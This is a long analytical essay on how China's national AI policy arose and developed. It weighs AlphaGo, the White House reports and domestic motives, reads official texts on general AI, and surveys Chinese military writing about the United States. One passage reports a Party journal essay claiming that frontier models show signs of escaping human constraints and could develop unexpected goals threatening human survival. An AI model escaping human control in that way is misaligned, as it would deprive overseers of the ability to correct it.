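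Pan thought AI was driven mainly by the growth of data and society's demand for the technology, and that these had always mattered more than research. Sensors, phones and the internet were producing information on a new scale, and China needed AI for its cities, factories, hospitals and farms. By his figures, more than 330 Chinese cities were already building "intelligent city" systems, and industrial robot sales in China had risen 54 percent in 2014.

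Pan, who headed the AI 2.0 study, wrote that machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. He wanted research to move away from imitating the human mind and towards systems that combine people with machines. He also cited Japan's fifth-generation computer project, a possible precedent for a crash programme, as a warning. That state programme spent $850 million between 1982 and 1992 trying to build machines that could reason, but made no breakthrough on the main technical problems. He concluded that software and innovation should lead, with hardware in support.

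### Sixteen months between the first match and the plan

The three-year AI plan came out in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its text describes it as a way of carrying out the Internet+ guidance of July 2015. Its goals for 2018 were to keep up with the world in AI technology and industry, develop several leading companies and create a market of around 100 billion yuan. Four agencies had to agree on it, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, and it covered nine areas, from basic research to smart homes and wearable devices. The agencies could hardly have started from nothing after the match and finished by May, though the match may have helped them finish.

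In July 2016 Beijing announced fifteen "megaprojects", large state research programmes that were to run until 2030, in fields such as quantum communication and neuroscience. AI was not among them. If the leadership had been badly shaken in March, it would probably have included AI, unless officials had settled the list much earlier. Officials added AI only in February 2017. Its standing in Beijing evidently rose between those dates, while the academy was working on its strategy and the White House published its first reports.

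The science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters in March 2017 that his ministry was drafting an AI plan, according to the Hangzhou magazine 杭州科技 (2017). That month, AI also appeared for the first time in the premier's annual government work report. In late May the New York Times reported that a multibillion-dollar AI initiative was in preparation, in an article that the Coalition for a Prosperous America reposted as *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?*

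AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, also took place in late May, about six weeks before the State Council completed its plan. The minister had announced the plan in March, so Ke Jie's defeat cannot have been the reason for it. The defeat could at most have affected some late wording or the timing of publication.

### The Sputnik claim

The best evidence for AlphaGo's influence comes from two unnamed professors who advised the Chinese government on the plan and spoke to The New York Times. Later accounts of what they said vary in strength. Quartz reported in July 2017 that, according to the professors, the Go defeats had "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. In early August, an article on the website of the think tank CNAS (2017) reported them as saying that the games galvanised politicians to invest. According to Ding, they called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" that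 made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. All three accounts rely on the same newspaper and the same two sources, so they do not corroborate one another. The professors were close to the process and may well have been right, but the claim that AlphaGo played a role is more modest than the famous claim that it was a "Sputnik moment".

Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher turned investor, popularised the idea that AlphaGo's victories were China's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol and that the country caught AI fever overnight. He concedes that the reaction did not quite match America's response to Sputnik, but stresses that the State Council's plan came less than two months after Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo. His evidence is strongest on entrepreneurs, students and investors, whom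 he could observe from his office in Beijing's technology district. It is weaker on the State Council, which was well into drafting the plan before Ke Jie played.

*China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, by Gregory Allen, gives a more careful argument for why a Go match might have mattered to a government. Sputnik alarmed Americans because it showed that rockets were a critical technology and that the United States was behind. Allen thinks China learned the same two lessons about AI from AlphaGo. Go has a special place in Chinese culture and strategic thought, which made the lessons hard to miss. Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu peaked for the year just after the Lee Sedol match. High-level seminars on the match followed, including one for military thinkers.

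But Allen was also urging Washington to spend more on AI, and describing China as an alarmed, determined rival helped his case. The timing also doesn't fit the Sputnik comparison. Mao announced plans for a Chinese satellite within eight months of Sputnik's launch, whereas the AI plan came sixteen months after the Lee Sedol match, and in between China left AI off a major funding list.

### The White House reports

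The Obama administration published two reports on AI in October 2016 and a third in December. They covered the government's role in AI, priorities for federal research, and the effects of automation on jobs. In 2017, Allen and Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, compared them with the Chinese plan and noticed similarities. Ding, who reports their comparison, takes the similarities as a sign that the Chinese drafters knew the American documents well.

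The plan's drafters almost certainly studied other countries' AI plans. In a book that Ding translated, researchers at the internet company Tencent and at an institute under the industry ministry wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in issuing a national AI strategy. Jiang, Xiong and Zhang (2020), who compared Chinese and American AI documents for an education journal, also describe China as closely following the international pace. Chinese readers evidently did not find this embarrassing. Government planners routinely study what other countries are doing, and the academy did too.

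However, the plan's technical core is older than the White House reports. The experts who met on 1 September 2016 intended to work on big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, hybrid human-machine intelligence and autonomous systems. All five topics reappear in Pan's article, in the State Council's plan and in the research calls that followed. If the drafters borrowed from the White House reports, they more likely did so in the passages on employment, law and ethics, which the reports discussed at length and the September list did not include. Such borrowing would show that the Chinese read American policy papers, but not that the papers made them want a plan.

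### Who else wanted a plan

Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, attributes the plan to domestic motives. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, he argues that it continues a long tradition of using science to close the gap between what the Chinese people need and what the economy can produce. The plan's drafters hoped AI would contain the cost of healthcare for an ageing population, improve transport in the largest cities and make officials more accountable. Military modernisation was one goal among several, and Creemers thinks it is a mistake to see the plan merely as a scheme for world domination.

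Zeng likewise writes that economic growth was the main aim and geopolitical advantage was an "add-on". Ding also considers economic benefit the immediate driving force, but he thinks Chinese planners used American strategy as a reference point.

Zeng's word seems too weak, because the State Council listed international competition before the economy among its reasons for the plan. Kania, writing in the same collection as Creemers, argues that China's leaders see AI innovation as a core part of international competition. The competitive and economic motives are hard to separate in any case. A government that wants growth from a technology will worry about foreign firms that dominate it, and officials who want money for growth can usually make a more persuasive case by mentioning foreign rivals.

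The Ministry of Science and Technology had its own reasons to want a plan. In another part of the collection, Triolo and Graham Webster describe the ministry as losing influence and see the plan as its attempt to stay relevant. The three-year plan of 2016 had divided responsibility for AI among four agencies. The 2017 plan placed a new coordinating office inside the science ministry and, by Ding's reading, did not mention the other three. But they were soon involved again. Fifteen ministries and commissions had seats in the office when it opened in November 2017, and a month later the industry ministry issued its own action plan. This competition could explain why the science ministry would have pushed for a plan in 2016 even without AlphaGo, though the match gave it a convenient argument.

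### Cause, acceleration and borrowed content

An event caused the plan if Beijing would not have made one without it, and accelerated the plan if Beijing would otherwise have made one later or with less ambition. The White House reports neither caused nor accelerated the original decision, because a leader had already approved the strategy. They could have helped AI become a megaproject the following February, and they probably supplied some of the plan's content. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to do much more than give the plan a larger audience.

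The Lee Sedol match is a better candidate. It could have caused the plan only if the academy's study began after the match and nothing else would have led to a similar plan. The second condition is hard to believe, because by early 2016 Beijing had an Internet+ policy that included AI, provinces were writing AI plans, companies were investing heavily and the engineering academy had long been studying related subjects such as big data and intelligent manufacturing. More plausibly, the match sped the plan up. It probably helped to turn AI from a subject for industrial planners into one that a national leader would endorse, and it may have raised the target from keeping up to leading. The three-year plan, which rested on the 2015 policy, aimed for parity overall and leadership only in some uses, while the strategy approved by September 2016 aimed to lead.

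The 2017 plan would therefore probably have gone ahead in the mild version of the counterfactual, where only the US government is silent. AlphaGo came from a private London laboratory with an American owner, and Washington's main earlier signal, the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy of 2014, mattered mostly to the Chinese military. The severe version, without the laboratories' results, is harder to judge. Without AlphaGo, Watson and Google's investments, Pan would have lacked many of his examples, and Beijing might have settled for another plan about robots and smart factories.

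### What the plan paid for

In an analysis headed "Not a Moonshot", Creemers contrasted the Chinese plan with the single, clear objective of sending a person to the moon and back. The plan reminded him of a list for Santa, with little explanation of how to achieve the items on it. He still expected Beijing to spend considerable resources on them.

The AI megaproject was the main new research programme. A rough estimate puts it at about $300 million, spread over many small projects. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be much less than the $15 billion Alibaba alone announced in October 2017 for research in AI and related fields. The estimate is also well below the cost of the Japanese project that Pan had described as a failure.

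The megaproject also worked more like an ordinary research grant with demanding conditions than a crash programme. The call for the first projects of 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, divides the work among the same five directions as before, each running from basic theory to applications. Its first topic is neural networks modelled on the brain. Applicants had to build a model with at least a million artificial neurons that could correct its own errors and learn from far fewer labelled examples. They then had to release the data, models and code, which secret weapons programmes do not do.

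Other agencies ran separate schemes. In its application rules for an AI industry project, the economic planning agency invited companies to develop deep-learning chips. It required each company to ship at least a million units and find uses in three or more fields. The industry ministry's action plan for 2018–2020, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), set targets for products such as connected cars and service robots. Local governments offered tax breaks, cheap rent and subsidies. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out.

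The local response was enthusiastic and badly coordinated. Eleven provincial governments set 2020 targets for their core AI industries that, by Zeng's count, totalled 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target. One widely cited estimate put the actual national figure for 2019 at 57 billion. Some companies relabelled existing products as AI to attract subsidies and investors, and Deloitte, in a report Zeng quotes, judged 90 percent or more of China's AI companies to be fake. A government pursuing a single difficult technical goal would not have spread its money so widely or had so little control over who received it.

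The plan clearly had only one of the five marks of a crash programme, the backing of the top leadership. It had many goals and no shared pool of computing power under one command. Its deadlines were for industrial output and international standing, and the State Council published it openly. Pan became head of a 27-member advisory committee in November 2017. But Ben Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found Chinese media reports of only one later event that the full committee attended, a work conference in February 2019.

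The science ministry did set one narrow and urgent goal. In October 2017 it announced a project to develop, by 2021, a neural-network chip with twenty times the performance and energy efficiency of the M40, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. The project was one of thirteen on a list of "transformative" technologies.

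## What official texts since 2018 say about general AI

The State Council's 2017 plan listed "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among many other research topics. Johnson points out that the Chinese wording includes *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the term that analysts now argue over, so the State Council was using it five years before ChatGPT. The Politburo has since used the term, and it has appeared in a five-year plan. Some analysts conclude from these texts that AGI has become a goal of the Chinese state, while others think the government mainly wants to put AI to use.

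### Which texts carry weight

The most authoritative Chinese texts are usually the least specific. Readouts, the summaries that the state news agency Xinhua publishes after Politburo meetings, rank highest. They set priorities for the whole Party but rarely include a sum of money or a deadline. State Council opinions (意见) come next. Ministries and provinces must carry them out and usually write their own plans for doing so. A five-year plan goes through the national legislature and covers almost everything the government does, so a brief mention there shows that a subject has approval but not that it is urgent. The premier's annual work report is a better guide to urgency because it sets tasks for the coming year.

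Ministry notices rank lower, but outsiders can learn from them who may apply for funding and what applicants have to build. An essay in *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, can make an argument respectable, but nobody has to act on it. Signed newspaper articles carry the least authority, although *People's Daily* sometimes uses them to explain a phrase from a Politburo readout.

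The Politburo makes decisions at its regular meetings, while its study sessions are more like rehearsed briefings. According to ChinaTalk, officials choose a lecturer and help fit the talk to the leader's priorities. One professor spent more than three months preparing, and a talk can go through up to three dress rehearsals. The sessions mostly spread views that Xi already holds, but action sometimes follows. A session on military affairs in July 2023 came a few months before a purge of nine generals.

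Seven texts bear most directly on general AI.

| Text | General AI | Main orders | Money | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session, October 2018 | Not mentioned | Basic research, core technologies, wide use | No sum | None named |
| Tan Tieniu's lecture to legislators, 2018 | A distant goal | None (advice only) | No sum | United States, repeatedly |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | One sentence | Develop it and guard against risks | No sum | None named |
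| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Not mentioned | Chips, software, applications, AI laws | Tax and procurement support, no sum | None named |
| AI+ opinions, August 2025 | Foundation models and agents | Use of AI in six broad areas | No sum | None named |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | "Exploration" of pathways | AI+, computing clusters, domestic chips | State purchases of computing services | "Fierce international competition" |
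| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | An "intelligence explosion" | None (advice only) | None | "Certain countries" |

### Before ChatGPT

At the October 2018 study session, Xi told the Politburo that AI would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. According to the readout in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), he urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" (无人区) beyond the existing frontier and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. Xi was already asking for Chinese leadership in AI research four years before ChatGPT, which is evidence against the view that Beijing only reacts to the United States. But he did not mention general AI, and he spent far more time on applications, from factories to elder care and public security.

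Xi also credited AI with a "lead goose" (头雁) effect, meaning it pulls other industries along behind it. Years later, *人工智能的“头雁”效应*, on the news site Huanqiu, illustrated the phrase with a steel mill in Liaoning where digital systems had raised labour productivity by 65 percent. A leader who values AI for improving other industries has little reason to stake everything on one laboratory result.

In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision professor and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture on AI to the legislature's standing committee. He called human-level machine intelligence the field's "grand ultimate goal" and described the move from specialised to general AI as an inevitable trend (translated in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, 2018). However, he told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting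 phase and that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's earlier slumps. He complained that local governments and investors had rushed into AI after AlphaGo without understanding AI's limits, and he called the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years a popular misconception. His main research proposal was a centre for basic AI science.

Tan's examples of work on general AI all came from abroad. He cited an American research strategy of October 2016, the ambitions of DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, and a Microsoft laboratory with more than 100 scientists. He compared China with the United States throughout, counting 1,325 high-quality papers on frontier AI topics by American researchers and 248 by Chinese researchers. He mentioned the American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, as a warning about relying on imported chips. Xi's readout from the same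 year does not name the United States. High-level texts evidently leave out the rival by convention, so the omission is not evidence that the leadership wasn't thinking about America.

The same convention still holds. The signed article *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026) compares Chinese and American models by name and describes the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project as an attempt to consolidate American advantage. No Politburo readout on AI discusses the United States this openly.

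### The sentence of April 2023

The Politburo first used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general, or general-purpose, AI) in April 2023, at a regular meeting on the economy. The whole passage is one sentence, 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险, which means that China should attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation, and take care to prevent risks. It doesn't mention a target, a budget or a responsible ministry.

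China's top leaders mentioned general AI five months after ChatGPT came out, and the timing was probably not a coincidence. But ChatGPT did not give Beijing the idea, since the 2017 plan had already listed general AI as a research topic.

The People's Daily article that explained the term as general-purpose AI also described it as still in its "early stages", according to ChinaTalk. The industry ministry then listed the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects involved data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry does not seem to have read the Politburo's sentence as an order to build a machine that could outthink people.

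### The study session of April 2025

Xi did not repeat the term at his second study session on AI, in April 2025. In the title of the readout, he calls on China to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications" (突出应用导向). In CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, overall planning of computing infrastructure, and help from tax policy and government procurement. He used the phrase "concentrate our efforts" only for core technologies such as high-end chips and basic software. That wording fits the secretive lithography programme much better than it fits AGI.

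Xi also called AI's risks "unprecedented" and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This was more specific than anything he had said about AI safety in 2018. He did not say which risks he meant.

DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* collects specialists' very different readings of the same page and a half. Helen Toner of CSET noticed that the text did not mention large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer-vision specialist from an older generation of AI research. She concluded that the leadership did not want to put the newer developments at the centre, at least in public. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society summed up the Politburo's mood as "game on for AI supremacy." He thought that the call for home-grown chips and software was a direct response to American policy, and that China's leaders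 increasingly believed the United States intended to reach AGI first and use its advantage against them.

Toner bases her reading on the text of the readout, which supports only the part of Triolo's reading about chips. The rest of his reading depends on what he believes the leaders fear, and he may well know something about that.

ChinaTalk suggests that DeepSeek's success was the obvious reason for holding the session, since three months of preparation starting in January would have ended in April. It also notes that both of Xi's AI sessions came about two and a half years after a famous foreign advance, the first after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and the second after ChatGPT's release. Two sessions are too few to establish a pattern, but a leadership that thought it was in a sprint would presumably not have waited until 2025 to hold the second one.

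### AI+ and the five-year plan

The State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025 turned the preference for applications into targets. More than 70 percent of potential users should have adopted new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The State Council wants AI in science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation.

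A country could meet all of these deadlines with AI well short of human level, and building the world's first AGI in a single data centre would not guarantee that it met any of them.

The opinions do cover advanced research. Johnson quotes instructions to build foundation models for science (科学大模型) faster and to explore new ways of doing research with AI. He also quotes the aim of changing "relations of production" (生产关系), a Marxist phrase for how a society organises work and ownership. A government is unlikely to use that phrase if it only has office software in mind. The State Council seems to expect AI to transform society through billions of uses.

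The five-year plan of March 2026 brought back the disputed term, calling for "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", as the writer Johanna Costigan translates it in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The government work report issued at the same time does not mention the term. Costigan infers that the leadership considers general AI worth pursuing over several years but not a pressing task for 2026.

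AI as a whole has become far more prominent. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of it in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The language can be warlike, with calls to "storm heavily fortified positions" and win the "strategic initiative". According to Triolo, the plan also covers national computing hubs, state purchases of computing services and cheaper computing for small firms. Around the same time, some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 percent. ChinaTalk's early 2025 judgement that Beijing treated AI as one priority among many is therefore out of date. In September 2026, Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AI was "far and away" the technology China's leaders cared about most.

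One measure in the plan, a National Unified Computing Power Network, would link data centres across the country and share out their capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that its purpose is to send work to data centres that would otherwise stand idle, because local governments had built too many in the wrong places. The network resembles part of a crash programme, but such a programme would need to concentrate the best chips in one place and make everyone else wait for them.

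The plan also moves away from central command in its treatment of companies. Ben Murphy of CSET points out that leading firms working on state-funded projects get more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners and to decide how to spend the money. This would allow a company such as DeepSeek to pursue AGI with official approval, but it wouldn't require any company to do so.

### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

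In November 2026 *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI, under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals people don't expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

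The essay breaks with what Beijing said publicly two months earlier. In September, China dismissed American AI leaders' talk of losing control of the technology as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). One essay does not prove that the leadership has changed its mind, since the view may have been *Qiushi*'s own. But the journal's editors stood by the passage, repeating it word for word in a shorter article on its website eleven days later.

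The *Qiushi* essay lists an intelligence explosion among risks that cross borders, after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. It calls for better monitoring, emergency plans and AI that always remains under human control. Because the great powers distrust each other, it recommends starting cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The main reason American strategists give for racing is that an intelligence explosion could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. The essay doesn't discuss that argument, and it doesn't call for slowing down or for getting there first.

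The essay names the United States only once, alongside Europe, in a passage on individual rights. It criticises unnamed "certain countries" (个别国家) for export controls and exclusive clubs, on grounds of access and fairness. Nothing in the text suggests that the author thinks America is about to win a decisive race.

The essay still matters for the counterfactual because it discusses an intelligence explosion in the Party's own journal. Leaders who had never heard of the idea would need a dramatic American cue to take an interest in it, but a weaker cue might now be enough.

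### The case that AGI has become a goal

Johnson bases his argument on the accumulation of texts and institutions, so it does not depend on any single phrase. General AI began as a research topic in the 2017 plan. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people. In 2023 the city issued measures to pool computing power, create open datasets and find "new paths" to general AI, including systems modelled on the brain. Anhui had a three-year plan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a software centre for general AI in 2024, and Shanghai announced a programme covering five branches of the subject in April 2025, the month of Xi's study session.

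Johnson thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Beijing prefers AGI or applications, because applications bring in revenue and public support, and advanced research gives China control over the technology those applications depend on. On this view, an official text that focuses on AI in hospitals and factories is not evidence against an AGI programme, because revenue from such applications would fund it.

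His best evidence is BIGAI, which opened two years before ChatGPT, had national backing, and aimed for something close to AGI in the American sense. The five-year plan, published after he wrote, also supports him because it gave the term a place in national planning that it lacked in 2021.

His weakest step is to count texts that don't use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI). He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" without using the word, and that the AI+ opinions made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. None of the phrases he quotes from the opinions contains the term. By that method, almost any ambitious AI policy would qualify. Official use of the term hasn't risen steadily either. The Politburo used it in 2023, Xi left it out in 2025, and it returned in 2026 as something to explore.

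### The case for applications first

The sceptics give more weight to the government's instructions than to its vocabulary. The central government has told officials in some detail how to use AI in manufacturing, public services and research, but it has not publicly told anyone to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, find that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and regard today's methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also doubt whether the top leaders want AGI at all.

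They see the Party's 2024 resolution on reform, which Xi helped to draft, as the better guide to what Beijing wants from AI. China needs a new source of growth to replace cheap exports, and AI could supply it if enough companies adopt it. In DigiChina's collection on the 2025 session, Loke adds that Beijing thinks it can win its competition with the United States through adoption. That would explain why, after ChatGPT's release, the government worked to make data and computing power more widely available rather than fund a few AGI champions.

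This reading accounts for more of the central texts, and ChinaTalk's staged debate also ends in the sceptic's favour. But the reading's supporters wrote in 2025, before the five-year plan and the *Qiushi* essay. They also rely heavily on one newspaper article for the meaning of the Politburo's 2023 sentence. And advisers who don't expect AGI soon can change their minds quickly when a new system appears.

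### The disputed phrases

The word *tongyong* (通用) means "in general use" or "for general purposes", and Chinese officials often use it in that ordinary sense. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). The phrase contrasts models for any purpose with models for a single industry such as steelmaking, though Johnson takes it as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. The *Qiushi* essay calls AI a general-purpose disruptive technology (通用颠覆性技术), and a few paragraphs later applies 通用 to open-source software used around the world.

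Experts also use the full term in the stronger sense. Tan gave "strong AI" and "multi-domain intelligence" as other names for general AI, which covers both meanings, and he took the human brain as his model. A China Daily interview in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* describes AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches the level of human intelligence. So "AGI" is a fair translation when BIGAI's scientists use the term. "General-purpose AI" is the safer translation in the Politburo's 2023 sentence, because the official explanation supports it and nothing else in the sentence suggests human-level machines. The term's meaning in the five-year plan is less clear. China already had plenty of models that could do several things in 2026, so there would have been no need to explore pathways to "general-purpose AI" if the term meant only that. The drafters probably had something more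 advanced in mind, though not necessarily a machine that matches people at nearly everything.

Two English translations also overstate Xi's phrase from April 2025, 占领先机、赢得优势. Johnson translates it as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and CSET as "seize this critical moment and win superiority". 先机 means an early opening, or the benefit of moving first, and nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive" or "critical". A plainer version would be "get in early and gain an advantage". Xi has spoken this way about technology for years. In 2013, according to the Huanqiu article, he told a study session in Beijing's technology district that China could not wait, look on or slacken in the face of a new technological revolution. China has not had a crash programme in all that time, so this kind of language does not signal one.

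The "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制) appears in the opening paragraph of the 2025 readout but not in the 2018 one. This change suggests that Xi wanted more state coordination. But the 2025 readout also calls for an innovation system "led by enterprises". Loke understands the combination as strong state support for breakthroughs that the market will deliver.

Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan repeatedly uses "accelerate" for developing and spreading AI. For general AI it uses "explore" (探索), a word that Chinese planners use for trials and uncertain ideas. According to Triolo, also in DigiChina's collection, the plan uses the same word for building ultra-large computing clusters. General AI and these clusters are the two items in the plan closest to an American-style push for AGI, and the drafters treated both as experiments.

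According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers prefer to translate 智能爆发 in the *Qiushi* essay as the looser "intelligence burst", which could mean just a period of fast progress. That reading is unlikely, because the same sentence mentions machines with unexpected goals and a threat to human survival. Someone who writes that almost certainly knows the Western argument about AI that improves itself.

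### What the texts leave out

Beijing would not publish an order for a secret programme. Newspapers did not report Mao's decision in January 1955 to build a bomb, and public documents would not have led anyone to the lithography laboratory in Shenzhen. But a careful reader could have learned from those documents that chips were a priority, because Chinese leaders mentioned them constantly. Public texts may therefore reveal that a subject is a priority even when they don't disclose a secret programme. If the same is true of AI, the mild language about general AI is modest evidence against a secret AGI programme. The evidence would be stronger if there were more cases to compare.

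Some official wording is meant for foreigners. Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science commission, promised that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The sceptic in a ChinaTalk debate cites this remark as evidence of caution, while the believer replies that a country in a race would say exactly this to avoid alarming its rival. The *Qiushi* essay came out three days before Xi met President Trump, so its author may have had American readers in mind as well as Chinese ones. Texts that instruct local officials are more trustworthy in this respect, because Beijing would hurt itself by misleading them. The AI+ opinions are among these texts, and they are about applications.

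Foreigners who rely on English versions of official Chinese texts miss some of their meaning. In 2025 Xi described AI as a potential "international" public good (国际公共产品), which Xinhua's English report translated as "global". ChinaTalk observes that an "international" good can go to friendly countries first. Official media also tend to give much less detail in English than in Chinese.

The texts also cannot be used to separate American cues from China's own motives. The Politburo's 2023 sentence on general AI followed ChatGPT, the 2025 session followed DeepSeek, and the five-year plan followed both, as well as three years of chip controls. Xi's 2018 call to enter "no man's land" and the founding of BIGAI show that China was interested in original AI research, and in general AI, before ChatGPT, but neither led to a crash programme in that period.

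The readouts only summarise Xi's closing remarks. Xinhua did not publish Zheng's April 2025 lecture or the discussion that followed. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, think it plausible that the Politburo discussed the risks of the most advanced systems at that session, but told DigiChina that they could not confirm it.

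## The United States in Chinese military writing and purchasing

Politburo readouts on AI do not mention the United States, but Chinese officers and defence engineers refer to it constantly. They cite American weapons projects and strategy papers, often to warn that China is falling behind. Their writing is good evidence that American moves influence how Chinese specialists think about military AI, but weaker evidence of what the state would do without those moves, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would be preparing to fight American forces even if those forces had no AI.

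### A count of 140 articles

The most systematic survey of this writing is *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng 2025), published in the journal *International Affairs*. Jinghan Zeng searched China's largest academic database for titles that contained both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事), and found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. Zeng reviewed each article and used software to count words. Most of the articles' authors worked at military institutes, universities and companies.

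The first article, from 1988, described American software that helped commanders make decisions, and urged China to have "some sense of urgency" about it. Hardly any other articles in the sample discussed the subject until 2015. Interest rose quickly in 2015 and 2016, and the number of articles kept growing around the time of the 2017 plan.

Ninety of the articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. Russia, Europe, Japan, Britain and Israel come next. Phrases such as "the US publishes", "the US proposes" and "American navy" are among the most common.

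Zeng concludes that American success is a primary source of anxiety for Chinese strategists and a model for them to copy. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, showed both attitudes in 2017 when he wrote that the leading military powers, above all the United States, were using AI to widen their lead, and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Other authors thought China also trailed Russia and Israel in practical uses of AI. Zeng found that they wrote about narrowing the gap rather than taking the lead, while many Americans worried that China had already won.

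In *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania (2017), an analyst of Chinese military technology, argues that the PLA was more ambitious and wanted to overtake the American military by being first to change how wars are fought. She quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, who called this "overtaking on a bend" (弯道超车). The two accounts are compatible, since the PLA would only need to overtake the American military if it were behind.

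### The Third Offset Strategy

In late 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced what became the Third Offset Strategy. The United States had twice before used technology to offset its rivals' strengths, first with nuclear weapons and later with stealth aircraft, precision weapons and the networks that connect sensors to them. The third offset would rely on machines that learn, teams of people and machines, and autonomous weapons. In a later paper for the Hoover Institution, Kania explains that the Pentagon adopted the strategy because China and Russia were becoming serious military competitors, partly by building better networks of their own, so the American cue was itself a response to Chinese modernisation.

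Chinese strategists saw the strategy as an attempt to restore America's lead. The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology, and according to Kania it feared another "generational gap" as well as a technological surprise attack. Its researchers followed the strategy closely and borrowed from it. Some adopted the American distinction between a person "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and a person "on the loop", who supervises the machine. They also studied Deep Green, a Pentagon research project of the mid-2000s meant to predict how a battle might develop and offer commanders options. That project had ended years earlier, so even a discontinued American project could evidently serve as a cue.

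In October 2017 Xi told the Party congress to speed up military "intelligentization" (智能化), the PLA's term for bringing AI into every part of warfare. The order covered everything from logistics to drones and did not set a single technical goal. Kania thinks the American strategy intensified a modernisation drive already under way. She traces some of the research to the 863 Programme, which supported early work on AI from the late 1980s.

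In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Dahm (2020), a retired American naval intelligence officer, puts more weight on Chinese doctrine. He argues that the PLA wants AI for a kind of war it has planned since the early 2000s, in which it would paralyse an enemy by attacking the information networks that connect its forces. Those networks are becoming too large and fast for people to analyse in real time, so an army with this doctrine would want AI whether or not the Pentagon had an AI strategy. Dahm also notes that Chinese authors often cite the Third Offset to make their own proposals sound urgent.

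The Third Offset therefore probably accelerated China's development of military AI without causing it. The effect may have been large, because Chinese officers learned from the strategy which technologies the world's strongest military was prioritising.

### What officers saw in AlphaGo

The PLA has little recent combat experience and usually learns from other countries' wars. Its thinking on AI, however, was influenced "not by a war but by a game," according to *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017). After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one Chinese commentator compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning a campaign. The Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, which has far more authority than any journal author, wrote that the victory showed AI's great potential in operational command, war-gaming and decision support.

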